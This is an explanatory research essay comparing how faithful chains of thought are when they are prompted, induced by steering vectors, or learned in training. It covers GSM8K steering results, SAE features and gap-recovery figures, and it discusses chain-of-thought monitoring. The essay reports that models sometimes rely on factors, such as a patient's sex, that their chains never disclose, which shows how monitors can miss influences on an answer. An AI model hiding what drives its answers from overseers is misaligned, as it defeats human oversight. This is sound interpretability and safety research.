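# Is reasoning induced by steering as faithful as reasoning learned in training?

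## Three ways to make a model reason, and what "faithful" means

Many large language models, which are neural networks that predict text, write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or chain for short. A model may write a chain because the prompt asks for one, because a researcher has altered its internal activations while it runs, which is called steering, or because training has made it do so by default, as in the newest models. The question is whether the chain describes how the model reached its answer equally well in all three cases. This matters to AI developers because they read chains to catch misbehavior. No published experiment appears to have run the same tests on prompted, steered and trained chains from one model, so the comparison has to draw on studies that each cover part of it.

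GSM8K is a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems. In one of them, four schools each send a girls' team and a boys' team to a basketball tournament, and each team has five players and a coach. The task is to work out how many people come. Each team has six people, so each school sends 12 and the four schools send 48.

### How written steps can do work

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run of the model is called a forward pass.

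The model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long vector of numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Attention, one of the two parts of a layer, moves information from the streams of earlier tokens to those of later ones.

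Information therefore travels up through the layers and forward through the text, but not back down through the layers. If a late layer computes that each school sends twelve people, the early layers can use that result only if the model writes "12" as a token, which then enters at the first layer on the next pass. This is why Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the chain to working memory and argue that any long enough series of dependent steps must pass through it at some point.

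Theoretical work makes the idea more precise. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a model's depth limits how many computations it can do in sequence without a chain, but writing T steps can raise that limit to T. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input's length adds significant power on sequential problems.

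All this applies to long problems, but twelve times four is a short one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates an upper bound on how many elementary operations a model can perform in sequence between one written token and the next. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound is 11,662. That is clearly a large capacity for unwritten computation, although an upper bound doesn't show how the model uses it. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct answered 46.7% of GSM8K questions correctly when told to answer directly, with an average output of 12 tokens. On a problem as short as twelve times four, the chain may produce the answer, or it may accompany an answer the model could have given without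 it.

### Prompts, vectors and training

A base model has learned only to predict text. Training it further to follow requests produces an instruction-tuned model, which reasons step by step mainly when prompted to. A phrase like "think step by step" is usually enough.

Steering leaves the prompt alone and changes the residual stream. If h is the activation vector at some layer, the researcher replaces it with

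h' = h + αv

where v is a direction in the same space, the steering vector, and α is a number that sets the strength. The model's weights stay as they were. Researchers differ mostly in where they get v.

The simplest way to compute a steering vector is to subtract one average activation from another. In *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Viteri (2024) ran about 300 questions through a model under two instructions, one to think step by step and one to answer immediately. They averaged the activations at one layer under each instruction and took the difference as v. Then they added v either once, while the model processed the prompt, or at every generated token with a smaller α. In the basketball problem, one of their examples, the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B without the vector counted six people per team and multiplied by four, which gives 24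 and leaves out half the teams. With the vector, it wrote 4 × (6 + 6) and got 48. Both outputs contain steps, so in this case the vector improved a chain more than it created one. This is also a single example that the researchers chose to print.

A difference of averages picks up everything that differs between the two instructions, including formatting and length. To avoid this, He and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits activations into many features, few of them active at once. Each feature has its own direction, so a researcher can raise or lower one without changing the others. The team looked for features whose activity differed most between step-by-step and direct prompting, tested which ones improved answers, and raised the chosen feature only at the first generation step.

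Another way to search for v is by optimization. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) ran a reasoning model's text through the corresponding base model and marked the places where the two predicted different next tokens. They then adjusted a set of vectors to move the base model's predictions at those places toward the reasoning model's.

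Training changes the model's weights. An RL-trained reasoning model comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many chains, a checker scores the final answers, and each update makes the chains that led to correct answers more likely. Korbak and colleagues point out that this process usually puts no direct pressure on the wording of the chain, which only has to help reach a rewarded answer. A prompted model's chain is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. This gives some reason to expect that trained models do more of their computation in the chain, but it is an argument about incentives and needs to be tested. A distilled reasoning model instead learns to imitate chains that a stronger reasoning model wrote. Its training rewards resemblance to the stronger model's text, whether or not the distilled model needs the steps.

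These categories overlap. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, group QwQ-32B with models trained by reinforcement learning, while Venhoff and colleagues class it as mixed because it first learned from written demonstrations. A method can also be both steering and training. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train only steering vectors. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer worked mostly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the response. When they removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. One could fairly describe that improvement as trained, steered or prompted.

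### Two senses of "faithful"

Researchers use "faithful" for two properties of a chain of thought. Causal reliance is how much changing the chain changes the answer. Disclosure is whether the factors that influenced the answer appear in the chain. Experimenters usually measure reliance by cutting or corrupting the chain, and disclosure by planting a hint in the prompt and looking for an acknowledgment of it in the chain.

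Suppose the basketball prompt also includes a remark that a professor thinks the answer is 40, which is what one gets by forgetting the coaches. Four things could happen:

| | The chain states what influenced the answer | The chain leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on the chain | The remark has no effect. The chain goes 6, 12, 48, and the answer is 48. Change the 12 to 10 and the answer becomes 40. | The remark tips the model into counting players only. The chain goes 5, 10, 40 and never mentions the professor. Change the 10 to 12 and the answer becomes 48. |
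| The answer does not depend on the chain | The chain states that the professor is probably right, and the answer is 40. Delete the chain and the answer is still 40. | The chain goes 6, 12, 48, and the answer is 40 all the same, because of the remark. |

In practice, models sometimes rely on factors they don't disclose in their chains of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models a hard medical-diagnosis task and selected cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain. That rules out post-hoc reasoning, in which the chain only supports an answer the model had already reached. They compared how often the model was right with and without the patient's sex in the prompt. Sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and the chains almost never mentioned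 its influence. A model can need the chain for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, while another factor affects the answer separately in a single forward pass.

The evidence for disclosure without reliance is weaker. Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted cues to an answer and tracked the probability of the model's final answer after each step of the chain. When QwQ-32B acknowledged the cue on graduate-level science questions, the cued answer was already probable before the first step and remained so throughout. The chain reported the cue's influence but seems to have added nothing to it. Editing the chain would provide stronger evidence, since a model can consider alternatives and return to its original answer without the measured probability changing. In some distilled models, they found the opposite: chains that didn't mention the cue still led the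 model toward the cued answer.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set out three more specific criteria for a faithful chain. The chain C should be sufficient, meaning that it leaves little uncertainty about the answer A (H(A | C) is low). It should be complete, meaning that the prompt P adds almost no information about the answer once the chain is given (I(P; A | C) ≈ 0). And it should be necessary, meaning that perturbing it changes the answer. They note that these properties are logically independent.

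Necessity is the same as causal reliance. Completeness resembles disclosure but is a weaker requirement. In the earlier example, the chain goes 5, 10, 40 after the professor's remark. This chain meets all three conditions, even though a reader learns nothing about the professor from it, because it determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing to it, and editing it changes the result.

The chain 6, 12, 48 appears twice in the table, once where it produces the answer and once where it has no effect on the answer, so reading the text more closely cannot distinguish the two cases. A chain that looks just like a trained model's could belong in any of the four cells.

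Accuracy doesn't show whether a chain is faithful either. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models changed their initial answer after writing a chain in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models, yet the instruction-tuned models often matched the distilled models' final accuracy. A hint to the correct answer can also raise accuracy whether or not the chain discloses it.

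### Where a steering vector enters

The possible causal paths are few enough to draw:

```
Any chain:              question → chain → answer
                        question ────────→ answer

Steered chains, also:   vector → chain → answer
                        vector ────────→ answer
```

A prompted or trained model can get from the question to the answer through the chain, or directly, as it does when it answers 48 with no steps. Usually both paths operate to some extent. Training changes how strong each path is but adds no new input while the model runs, whereas steering adds a vector. The vector can change what the model writes, which then changes the answer. It can also act directly on the activations that produce the answer, in which case the chain could have no effect on the answer, even though the chain and the better answer appeared together.

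Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They took activations from the last token before the chain, averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the averages as v. Adding v at every later token often flipped the answer. But they also added it at the answer itself, and they acknowledge that part of the effect may be a direct push on the final choice. They suggest that separating this push from the effect of the changed reasoning would require stopping the steering before the answer phrase begins.

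Their vector points toward a particular answer. There is no obvious reason why a vector that sets off reasoning would favor 48 over 24, so its direct effect on the answer may well be smaller, but that is a guess until someone measures it. Timing should matter too. In the continuous version of Zhang and Viteri's method, the vector is still present when the model writes its answer. He et al. intervene once, at the start, so the vector can then affect the answer only through the text or through whatever attention carries forward from that one altered position.

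Swapping chains between the two conditions would settle much of this. In one test, the unsteered model gets the steered chain, cut off at 4 × 12. If it answers 48, the text alone is enough to produce the effect. In the other, the steered model gets the unsteered chain, cut off at 4 × 6. If it avoids 24 more often than the unsteered model does with the same text, the vector affects the answer independently of the text. The accuracy scores reported for steered models by Zhang and Viteri and by He and colleagues combine both effects.

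## Reasoning set off by a prompt or a steering vector

In 2024, Zhang and Viteri compared their steering vector with step-by-step prompting on four benchmarks. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 73.9% with the prompt, 79.2% when they added the vector once, and 78.3% when they added it at every token. Its averages over all four benchmarks were 69.8%, 71.5% and 71.5%, and the gaps for Mistral 7B were similarly small. These results suggest that a vector can do about as well as the usual prompt. A lead of one or two points is little evidence that steering is better, because they chose the vector's layer and strength by searching over settings.

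It is harder to tell how much reasoning the vector set off. Zhang and Viteri did not report benchmark scores for the models with neither the prompt nor the vector, and instruction-tuned models often write out steps on math problems without being asked, as Mistral did with the basketball teams. To address this, He and colleagues told the model not to reason, then steered it to reason despite that instruction.

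### One feature, raised once

He and colleagues used two prompts for each question. In the direct prompt, they asked for the answer without explanations. In the step-by-step prompt, they asked the model to analyze the information, deduce intermediate conclusions and then finalize the answer. They used 1,000 questions from the GSM8K training set to search for SAE features.

They did this for six instruction-tuned models, two each from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. One feature was enough for each Llama model, such as feature 8629 at layer 19 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used five features for each Qwen model and ten for each Gemma model.

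The only push comes when the model has read the prompt and is computing probabilities for the first token of its response. In an example from Llama-3.1-8B, the most probable first tokens without steering were ones like "$", "16" and "12", which begin an answer. With the feature raised, the most probable token was "Let", which usually begins an explanation. These are the results for that model on GSM8K:

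| Condition | Accuracy | Average tokens in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 24.5% | 17 |
| Direct prompt, a random feature raised (ten runs) | 26.1% | 29 |
| Direct prompt, average-difference vector added | 68.4% | 88 |
| Direct prompt, feature 8629 raised | 73.3% | 83 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 79.3% | 234 |

Raising one feature a single time gave about 90% of the improvement that the step-by-step prompt gave, with about a third of the text. Some of the difference in length probably comes from the prompts, since the step-by-step prompt calls for an analysis with intermediate conclusions, while the steered model's prompt still includes an instruction to skip explanations.

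The first word may account for much of the effect, as it did for the vector that Sinii and colleagues trained. A simple control would start the response with "Let" and leave the activations unchanged. If accuracy still rose to about 73%, feature 8629 would matter only because it starts an explanation.

The average-difference vector in the table is the same kind of direction as Zhang and Viteri's, but He and colleagues computed it at the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B it did nearly as well as the single feature. In Gemma-3-4B it raised GSM8K accuracy only from 8.4% to 16.2%, while SAE features raised it to 74.0%. In Qwen3-4B it barely changed accuracy (34.5% and 34.6%), while SAE features raised it to 60.0%. He and colleagues suggest that an averaged vector picks up differences specific to the dataset it came from. The average-difference vector also helped little on their logic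 task, a BIG-Bench Hard task that asks for the order of three objects.

On that task, though, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 50.8% to 56.0% with the averaged vector, while every response stayed three tokens long. A gain of five points on one small task could be chance. If it is real, the vector must have acted on the answer directly, because three tokens are too few for a chain of thought.

### What the feature responds to

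A feature that only makes a model write words like "First" and "Next" could still raise accuracy, because calculations tend to follow those words. To test whether feature 8629 works this way, He and colleagues wrote a pseudo-reasoning prompt. It asked the model to restate the problem in detailed steps, using words like "First" and "Therefore", but not to calculate anything before answering. Feature 8629 was even less active under this prompt than under the direct prompt. Prompts that asked the model to think, explain or solve carefully activated the feature, in some cases more strongly than the step-by-step prompt.

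So the feature doesn't seem to track formatting. It might track a request to reason rather than the reasoning itself. He and colleagues measured its peak activity in the first 20 tokens of the response on 200 questions. The peak was higher under the step-by-step prompt than under the direct one, but it didn't predict correctness under either prompt. They conclude that the feature marks a mode of responding rather than the quality of the reasoning. Raising the feature's activity added little when the model already had the step-by-step prompt, which is consistent with that conclusion.

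They call the link between the feature and ordinary prompted reasoning a strong association, but the correlation between prompt and peak activity was only 0.14. The average peak under the step-by-step prompt was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so the feature was probably close to zero on most questions. They steered at a strength of 15, which may not be on the same scale but seems to push the feature well outside its normal range. Even if steering the feature induces reasoning, the prompt may induce it through a different mechanism.

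The features also depend on the questions used to find them. The team repeated the search with the logic task and with GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and compared the top 25 candidates from each. GSM8K shared about five of its 25 with GPQA and about four with the logic task, while GPQA and the logic task shared about 11.

### Where steering didn't help, and a likely length limit

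On GPQA itself, steering did little or nothing for the instruction-tuned models, and step-by-step prompting didn't help consistently either. He and colleagues infer that these questions depend less on multi-step reasoning. In some cases, when they activated the features strongly, the model wrote that step-by-step reasoning was unnecessary and answered at once. The feature they found using GPQA questions was still useful on other tasks, improving results on GSM8K and the logic task.

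A token limit may explain part of this. Qwen3-4B's prompted responses on GPQA averaged 510 tokens. Since response lengths normally vary a lot, that average suggests that a 512-token limit cut off nearly all of them. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, so responses that were cut off never reached it. Accuracy was 18.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

A limit like that would also have lowered Qwen3-4B's prompted score on GSM8K, where responses averaged 421 tokens and accuracy was 61.1%. Steering scored 60.0% with 141 tokens. The scores are close, but the limit may have hidden a larger advantage for prompting. The main comparison, in Llama-3.1-8B, is less likely to have this problem. Its prompted responses averaged 234 tokens, so most of them should have finished, and prompting still scored six points higher than steering.

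In one other experiment, He and colleagues allowed much longer responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled reasoning model, and steering did help on GPQA. Accuracy was 34.3% with direct answers, 41.4% with steering and 42.9% with ordinary reasoning, and both kinds of chain ran to more than 3,500 tokens. On GSM8K the three figures were 36.8%, 74.8% and 77.4%. Because this model had already learned to write long chains, the vector was probably restoring behavior that the direct prompt had suppressed. The result still shows that written reasoning can improve accuracy on GPQA when a model has been trained to reason and is allowed enough tokens.

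Qwen3 is a similar case. Its developers trained it with a prompt switch that turns extended reasoning on or off, and He and colleagues turned it off in their direct prompt. Steering still produced coherent multi-step reasoning. We can't tell from this whether the vector triggered the kind of reasoning a prompt brings out or the kind Qwen3 learned in training.

### Long chains and wrong answers

He and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment. They gave Qwen3-4B the step-by-step prompt and subtracted the contribution of the top 25 reasoning-related features at layer 29 from the residual stream at every token of the prompt and response. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, while average length rose from 421 tokens to 479. On the logic task, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 62.8% and average length fell from 458 tokens to 401.

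The researchers take this as evidence that long responses alone aren't enough for reliable reasoning. That seems right, since a model asked for steps can produce hundreds of tokens and still be wrong nearly nine times in ten. This matters for anyone who judges a steering method by whether the output looks like reasoning.

Qwen3-4B scored 34.5% with the direct prompt, which elicits no chain. The suppressed model scored much lower, which suggests that these fluent chains do affect its answers. If they had no effect, its score would be roughly the same as without a chain.

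The chain may have been wrong but still controlled the answer. In the basketball problem, for example, the model might multiply four schools by six people in the chain and then answer 24. Or the chain might correctly reach 48 and the model might then give a different answer, in which case the chain no longer controls the answer. Accuracy and length can't distinguish these two cases, so one would have to read the chains or, better, edit them and see whether the answers change.

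If responses had a length limit, as seems likely, the model may have reasoned adequately on GSM8K but too slowly to finish. Suppose the limit was 512 tokens and the correct 12.1% of responses averaged 240 tokens. The overall average would still be 479 if every wrong response had been cut off before it reached an answer. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the GSM8K figures don't rule out this explanation. It fits the logic task less well, because responses there became shorter as accuracy fell. I expect suppression did some real damage on that task.

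The intervention may also have damaged an ability more general than written reasoning. Subtracting 25 features at every token is a much bigger change than raising five of them once. If the same subtraction pushed accuracy far below 34.5% under the direct prompt, the features would be needed for arithmetic whether or not the model writes out its steps.

### One push or a continuous one

Suppression acted on every token, while the steering that triggered reasoning acted on only one. This difference affects how much of a steered model's improvement the generated text can explain. That conclusion is an inference from how the models run; neither Zhang and Viteri nor He and colleagues measured it.

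When a language model generates text, it keeps a cache of the vectors that attention will need from earlier tokens at every layer, so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector to the activations at layer 19 once, at the last token of the prompt. This changes the probabilities for the first token of the response and the vectors that the layers above 19 cache for that position. The model then runs unmodified, so the steering vector can affect the answer only through the text already written or through the changed vectors in the cache.

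This makes it fairly easy to give the unsteered model a chain steered by a one-time push. The researcher only has to discard the cache and have the model reread the prompt and the chain, which removes every effect of the vector except its effect on the text.

Zhang and Viteri's one-time steering differs slightly because they applied it while the model processed the prompt. If it altered the representations of many prompt tokens, the model could attend to all of them later, which makes a direct influence more plausible.

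He and colleagues moved the push to later steps of the response. Raising the single feature worked at the first step, lost most of its effect right after that, and soon made no difference. A push at the third token changes the cache just as one at the first does, so a short delay shouldn't matter so much if the effect came mainly through the cache. The result fits better with an effect that runs through the opening words. It isn't decisive, because some direct answers are only about three tokens long, and a late push may arrive after the model has answered. The effect of raising ten features together weakened more gradually with delay.

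Continuous steering affects every later token, so it can change what the model writes at each step, how it processes the steps already written, and the final number it gives. Discarding the cache therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the text unless the researcher also stops steering before the answer, as Cox and colleagues suggested for vectors that point toward a chosen answer.

When Zhang and Viteri steered continuously rather than only at the start, they used a much smaller strength to avoid pushing the model too far (1 instead of 20 in Llama 3 8B, and 0.5 instead of 10 in Mistral). The two methods had almost the same average accuracy, so continuing to steer after the start seems to add little overall. But in Mistral, steering only at the start scored higher on a set of school science questions (66.6% against 62.7%) and lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (48.2% against 52.3%).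 With two models and separately tuned settings, it is hard to tell whether those differences are meaningful.

The one-time push is clearly the better choice for studying faithfulness, because its direct effect is easier to separate from the effect of the text.

### Do prompts and vectors change the same things?

If steering and prompting put a model into the same internal state, we could learn a lot about steered chains of thought from tests of prompted ones. Similar accuracy isn't enough to show that the internal states are the same.

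Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured the difference by treating a prompt as if it were a steering vector. They had a model respond under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic. Then they ran the same response through the model without the instruction and subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get the instruction's contribution at each token. The instruction had strong effects at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could have gone another way, but barely any at many other tokens. The usual steering vector, by contrast, adds the same amount at every token.

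To compare a steering method with a prompt, they divided the distance between the two changes by the size of the prompt's change:

relative error = ‖Δ_prompt − Δ_steering‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖

A value of 0 means that steering reproduced the prompt's effect exactly, and 1 means that the steered activations were no closer to the prompted ones than unsteered activations were. In Llama-3.2-3B, adding a constant vector at one layer gave a value above 1 at that layer, so steering moved the activations there further from the prompted ones. In later layers the value dropped below 1, so the rest of the network had partly turned the vector's uniform effect into something more like the prompt's pattern.

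Two prompts with the same meaning don't produce identical activations either, and Heyman and Vandeputte used reworded instructions as a baseline. They also trained a method that steers at every layer and computes a separate strength for each token. From layer 10 onward, its activations were closer to the original prompt's than a reworded prompt's were. Vectors can therefore imitate a prompt very closely, but doing so took training for that purpose, which neither Zhang and Viteri nor He and colleagues did.

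Another of their experiments shows how far behavior and internal state can diverge. They steered models to follow formatting instructions, such as writing a required number of sections. Phi-3-mini scored 72.5% when prompted. Steering it at one layer with token-specific strengths achieved 62.8% when they trained the steering to make the prompted responses more likely, with no requirement to resemble the prompt internally, but only 29.3% when they trained it to match the prompted activations.

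Heyman and Vandeputte tested personality traits, formats and other concepts, not reasoning, so applying their results to chains of thought is a guess. But there is at least one reason to expect prompted and steered chains to differ. A model with a step-by-step prompt can attend to that instruction at every token of its chain, while He and colleagues' steered model has an instruction to answer directly in the same place. The activations therefore probably differ even where the two chains have the same words.

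A more unified picture comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They describe a model as having a degree of belief in a concept, for instance that it should answer as a narcissist would. Examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept, and steering changes the prior, which is the belief the model starts with. If p is the probability of an answer that fits the concept, N the number of examples and α the strength of steering, then

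log(p / (1 − p)) = b + aα + γN^k

Here b is the model's starting inclination, a and γ set how much steering and examples count, and k is below 1 because each further example adds less than the last. The effects of steering and examples are added together, so more of one can make up for less of the other. With made-up values of b = −4, γ = 1 and k = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach even odds. If steering adds 2 to the right-hand side, the model needs only four.

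Because the terms add, a small amount of extra steering can flip the behavior when the probability is near even odds, but hardly changes the probability when it is far from them. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama-3.1-8B on five sets of yes-or-no questions about personality. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior.

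If reasoning step by step is a concept of this sort, the account explains why steering at the first token alone can do nearly as much as a prompt. At that token the model begins either an answer or an explanation, and the steering is enough to switch it to an explanation. But the formula predicts the odds of a single answer token. It doesn't cover a chain of 83 tokens in which each step changes the evidence for the next. The fit also broke down when steering was too strong, and in some models steering had no clear effect. Finally, the formula would give the same prediction for two interventions with quite different effects inside the model. The account is therefore compatible with Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements, because steering and prompting can shift the same choice by the same amount and still produce different activations.

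In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave GSM8K math questions to two small base models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, either alone or after three worked examples with steps. They copied SAE feature values at the last input token from the run with examples into the run without, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. Copying the features made the correct answer more likely in the larger model. In the smaller model, it did not reliably help and often made the correct answer less likely.

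This looks like evidence that a step-by-step prompt creates a state that can be transplanted, roughly as steering assumes. However, Chen and colleagues found that copying randomly chosen features often helped the correct answer more than copying the features that differed most between the runs. They argue that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. Alternatively, some of the gain may come just from passing the activations through the autoencoder, since most SAE features are inactive on any one input and copying a random handful should change very little. Chen and colleagues also trained a separate SAE for each condition, so a feature in one may not correspond to the feature with the same number in the other.

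Chen and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models, but their experiment can't establish this because they intervene at the end of the input, before the model has written any reasoning. If the copied features make the right answer more likely, they do so without any reasoning text in between.

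## How much of trained reasoning steering can reproduce

Steering at the first token can start a chain of reasoning, but trained reasoning models also take steps partway through, such as checking a result or dropping an approach that isn't working. Venhoff and colleagues tested whether steering vectors could make a base model take these steps at the right moments, and how close that would bring its accuracy to a trained model's. Their answer changed a great deal between the first version, in 2025, and the version presented at ICML in 2026.

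### Building a reasoning model out of vectors

They first built a list of the kinds of steps reasoning models take. They took about 430,000 sentences from reasoning models' answers to some 12,000 questions, averaged the activations within each sentence, and trained SAEs on the averages. SAEs often have thousands of features, but the ones they settled on had 5 to 15, with at most three active for any sentence, so each feature had to cover a broad kind of step. A language model then named the features from example sentences. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the names included "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations".

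The categories seem fairly reliable. When the team retrained one of these SAEs from five random starting points, 93% of the features matched across runs. A person named one model's 15 categories without seeing the automatic names, and the two sets of names agreed fully for eight categories and partly for six.

The team then trained one steering vector per category. They assigned a category to each token where the base model would have departed from the reasoning model's chain of thought, and optimized that category's vector on those tokens. At the same time, they trained a small network to set the steering strength each time a vector was applied.

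The combined model then writes an answer as follows:

1. The base model and the reasoning model each predict the next token from the text so far.
2. If they agree, that token goes into the text.
3. If they disagree, the SAE reads the reasoning model's activations and picks the most active category.
4. The base model runs with that category's vector added, and its new prediction goes into the text.

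In the basketball problem, the base model might be about to write 4 × 6 where the reasoning model would write 4 × 12. The SAE might pick a calculation category, whose vector would push the base model toward careful calculation, but the base model would still have to produce the 12 itself.

### The 91% result

The best-known figure from 2025 is for the base model Qwen2.5-32B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the base model scored 63.4%, the combined model 84.4% and QwQ-32B 86.4%. Gap recovery is the share of the distance between the base model and the reasoning model that the combined model covers:

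gap recovery = (combined − base) / (reasoning − base)

For this pair it is (84.4 − 63.4) / (86.4 − 63.4) = 21.0 / 23.0, or 91%.

Much of that gain did not require the right vector at the right time. A single general bias vector, with no categories, raised the base model to 76.8%, closing 58% of the gap. Steering at random times gave 77.8%, and random vectors gave 77.2%. The correct vectors at the correct times therefore added about seven points, or roughly 30% of the gap. The paper's title, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, refers to this part of the gain.

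In the 2025 version, the reasoning model determined when each vector was applied and also selected among candidate tokens, keeping the one to which it assigned the highest probability. Suppose the candidates after "4 ×" were 6 and 12. If the reasoning model picks 12, the chain reaches 48 because of that choice. Some of the gap recovery attributed to the base model and its vectors therefore came from the reasoning model's token choices.

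The method also failed with Llama-3.1-8B as the base model and a distilled model built from it as the target, recovering only 3.5% of the gap on MATH500.

### The revised result

In the 2026 version, Venhoff and colleagues stopped selecting among candidate tokens and steered only where the two models disagreed. They also gave the base model a bare question-and-answer prompt, so that any reasoning would have to come from the vectors.

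They tested nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models belong to the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, trained by reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5 base models. Another four learned to imitate chains written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The ninth was QwQ-32B. Three of the pairs share the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which makes for the cleanest comparison. Their scores on MATH500 were:

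| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Combined | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Over three sets of math problems, the method recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for the four RL-trained models. For the distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, which matches the average over GSM8K and MATH500. Including the third set lowers the average to about 8.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method recovered only 1.2% of the gap on MATH500.

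The pair that recovered 91% of the gap now recovers 14%, partly because QwQ-32B scored higher this time, which widened the gap. But if the combined model had kept its old score of 84.4%, it would still have recovered 63% of the wider gap, so most of the fall comes from the combined model scoring lower. The most likely cause is that the reasoning model no longer helps choose the tokens, but this is a guess, because the team changed several things at once and did not test them separately on this pair.

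The claim is therefore narrower than in 2025, when it was that reasoning models in general mostly learn when to use abilities the base model already has. It now applies to models trained purely by reinforcement learning (RL), while imitation seems to add abilities, or at least to change existing ones considerably. Classifying QwQ-32B as mixed is fair, but it sharpens the main contrast between RL-trained and distilled models. In an earlier conference abstract, Venhoff and colleagues counted five RL-trained models and four distilled ones, so QwQ-32B must have been among the five. Putting it back there would lower the RL average in the final figures from 76% to about 65%.

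### How far to trust the contrast

The new ablations are much more favorable to the method than the old ones. They show that the choice of vector and the timing of steering both matter for the 1.5-billion and 32-billion-parameter RL-trained pairs, where the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing a random category at each steered position reduced recovery to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the learned vectors with random directions made the combined model worse than the base model alone. Steering at random positions also made the small model worse and reduced the large one's recovery to 28%.

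Both choices still come from the reasoning model, though, which reads the whole text as the base model writes it. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few vectors, used on only 5 to 12% of tokens in the RL-trained pairs, can't carry enough information to dictate correct answers. This doesn't quite follow, because a 500-token response with 12% of its tokens steered contains 60 choices among ten categories. Those choices could encode about 200 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only ten. Still, nobody trained the categories to encode answers, and it is hard to see how they would come to do so. The choices could easily convey the reasoning model's judgment about the state of the solution, however. If its activations register an error that the base model would have missed, steering would push the combined model to check its work at that point.

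Another problem is that the reasoning models were instructed to reason step by step and the base model was not. The gap therefore includes any improvement the instruction alone would have made to the base model's score. Testing the base model with the instruction but no vectors would control for this. If the instruction alone recovered half the gap, the vectors' contribution would look much smaller.

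Steering also recovered less of the improvement from training in larger models, which the averages don't show. On MATH500, recovery was 95% and 83% for the two smallest RL-trained models, but 50% and 60% for the two largest. The smallest model had only nine points to recover and scored 36.6% after training. Where reinforcement learning improved a model most on hard problems, the vectors did not reproduce 40 to 50% of the improvement.

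The team acknowledges two possible explanations for the low recovery in distilled models. Imitation may install new ways of reasoning, or the procedure for finding vectors may work poorly on these models. The distilled models' text differs more from what a base model would write than the RL-trained models' text does. In the pair with R1-Distill-32B, steering acted on about 23% of tokens, twice the share in the RL-trained pair of the same size. A dozen vectors may be too few to bridge a difference in style that large, whether or not the distilled models learned new ways of reasoning. All the RL-trained models here share one training recipe, and all the distilled models share one teacher, so the contrast may not hold for reinforcement learning and imitation in general.

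### A direction that works only after training

Separate evidence comes from the Llama pair, where steering failed. Distilled models backtrack, meaning they abandon one approach and try another, often after writing "Wait". *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) found that distilled models did this much more often than ordinary ones, and that adding a vector made them backtrack more, while subtracting it made them backtrack less.

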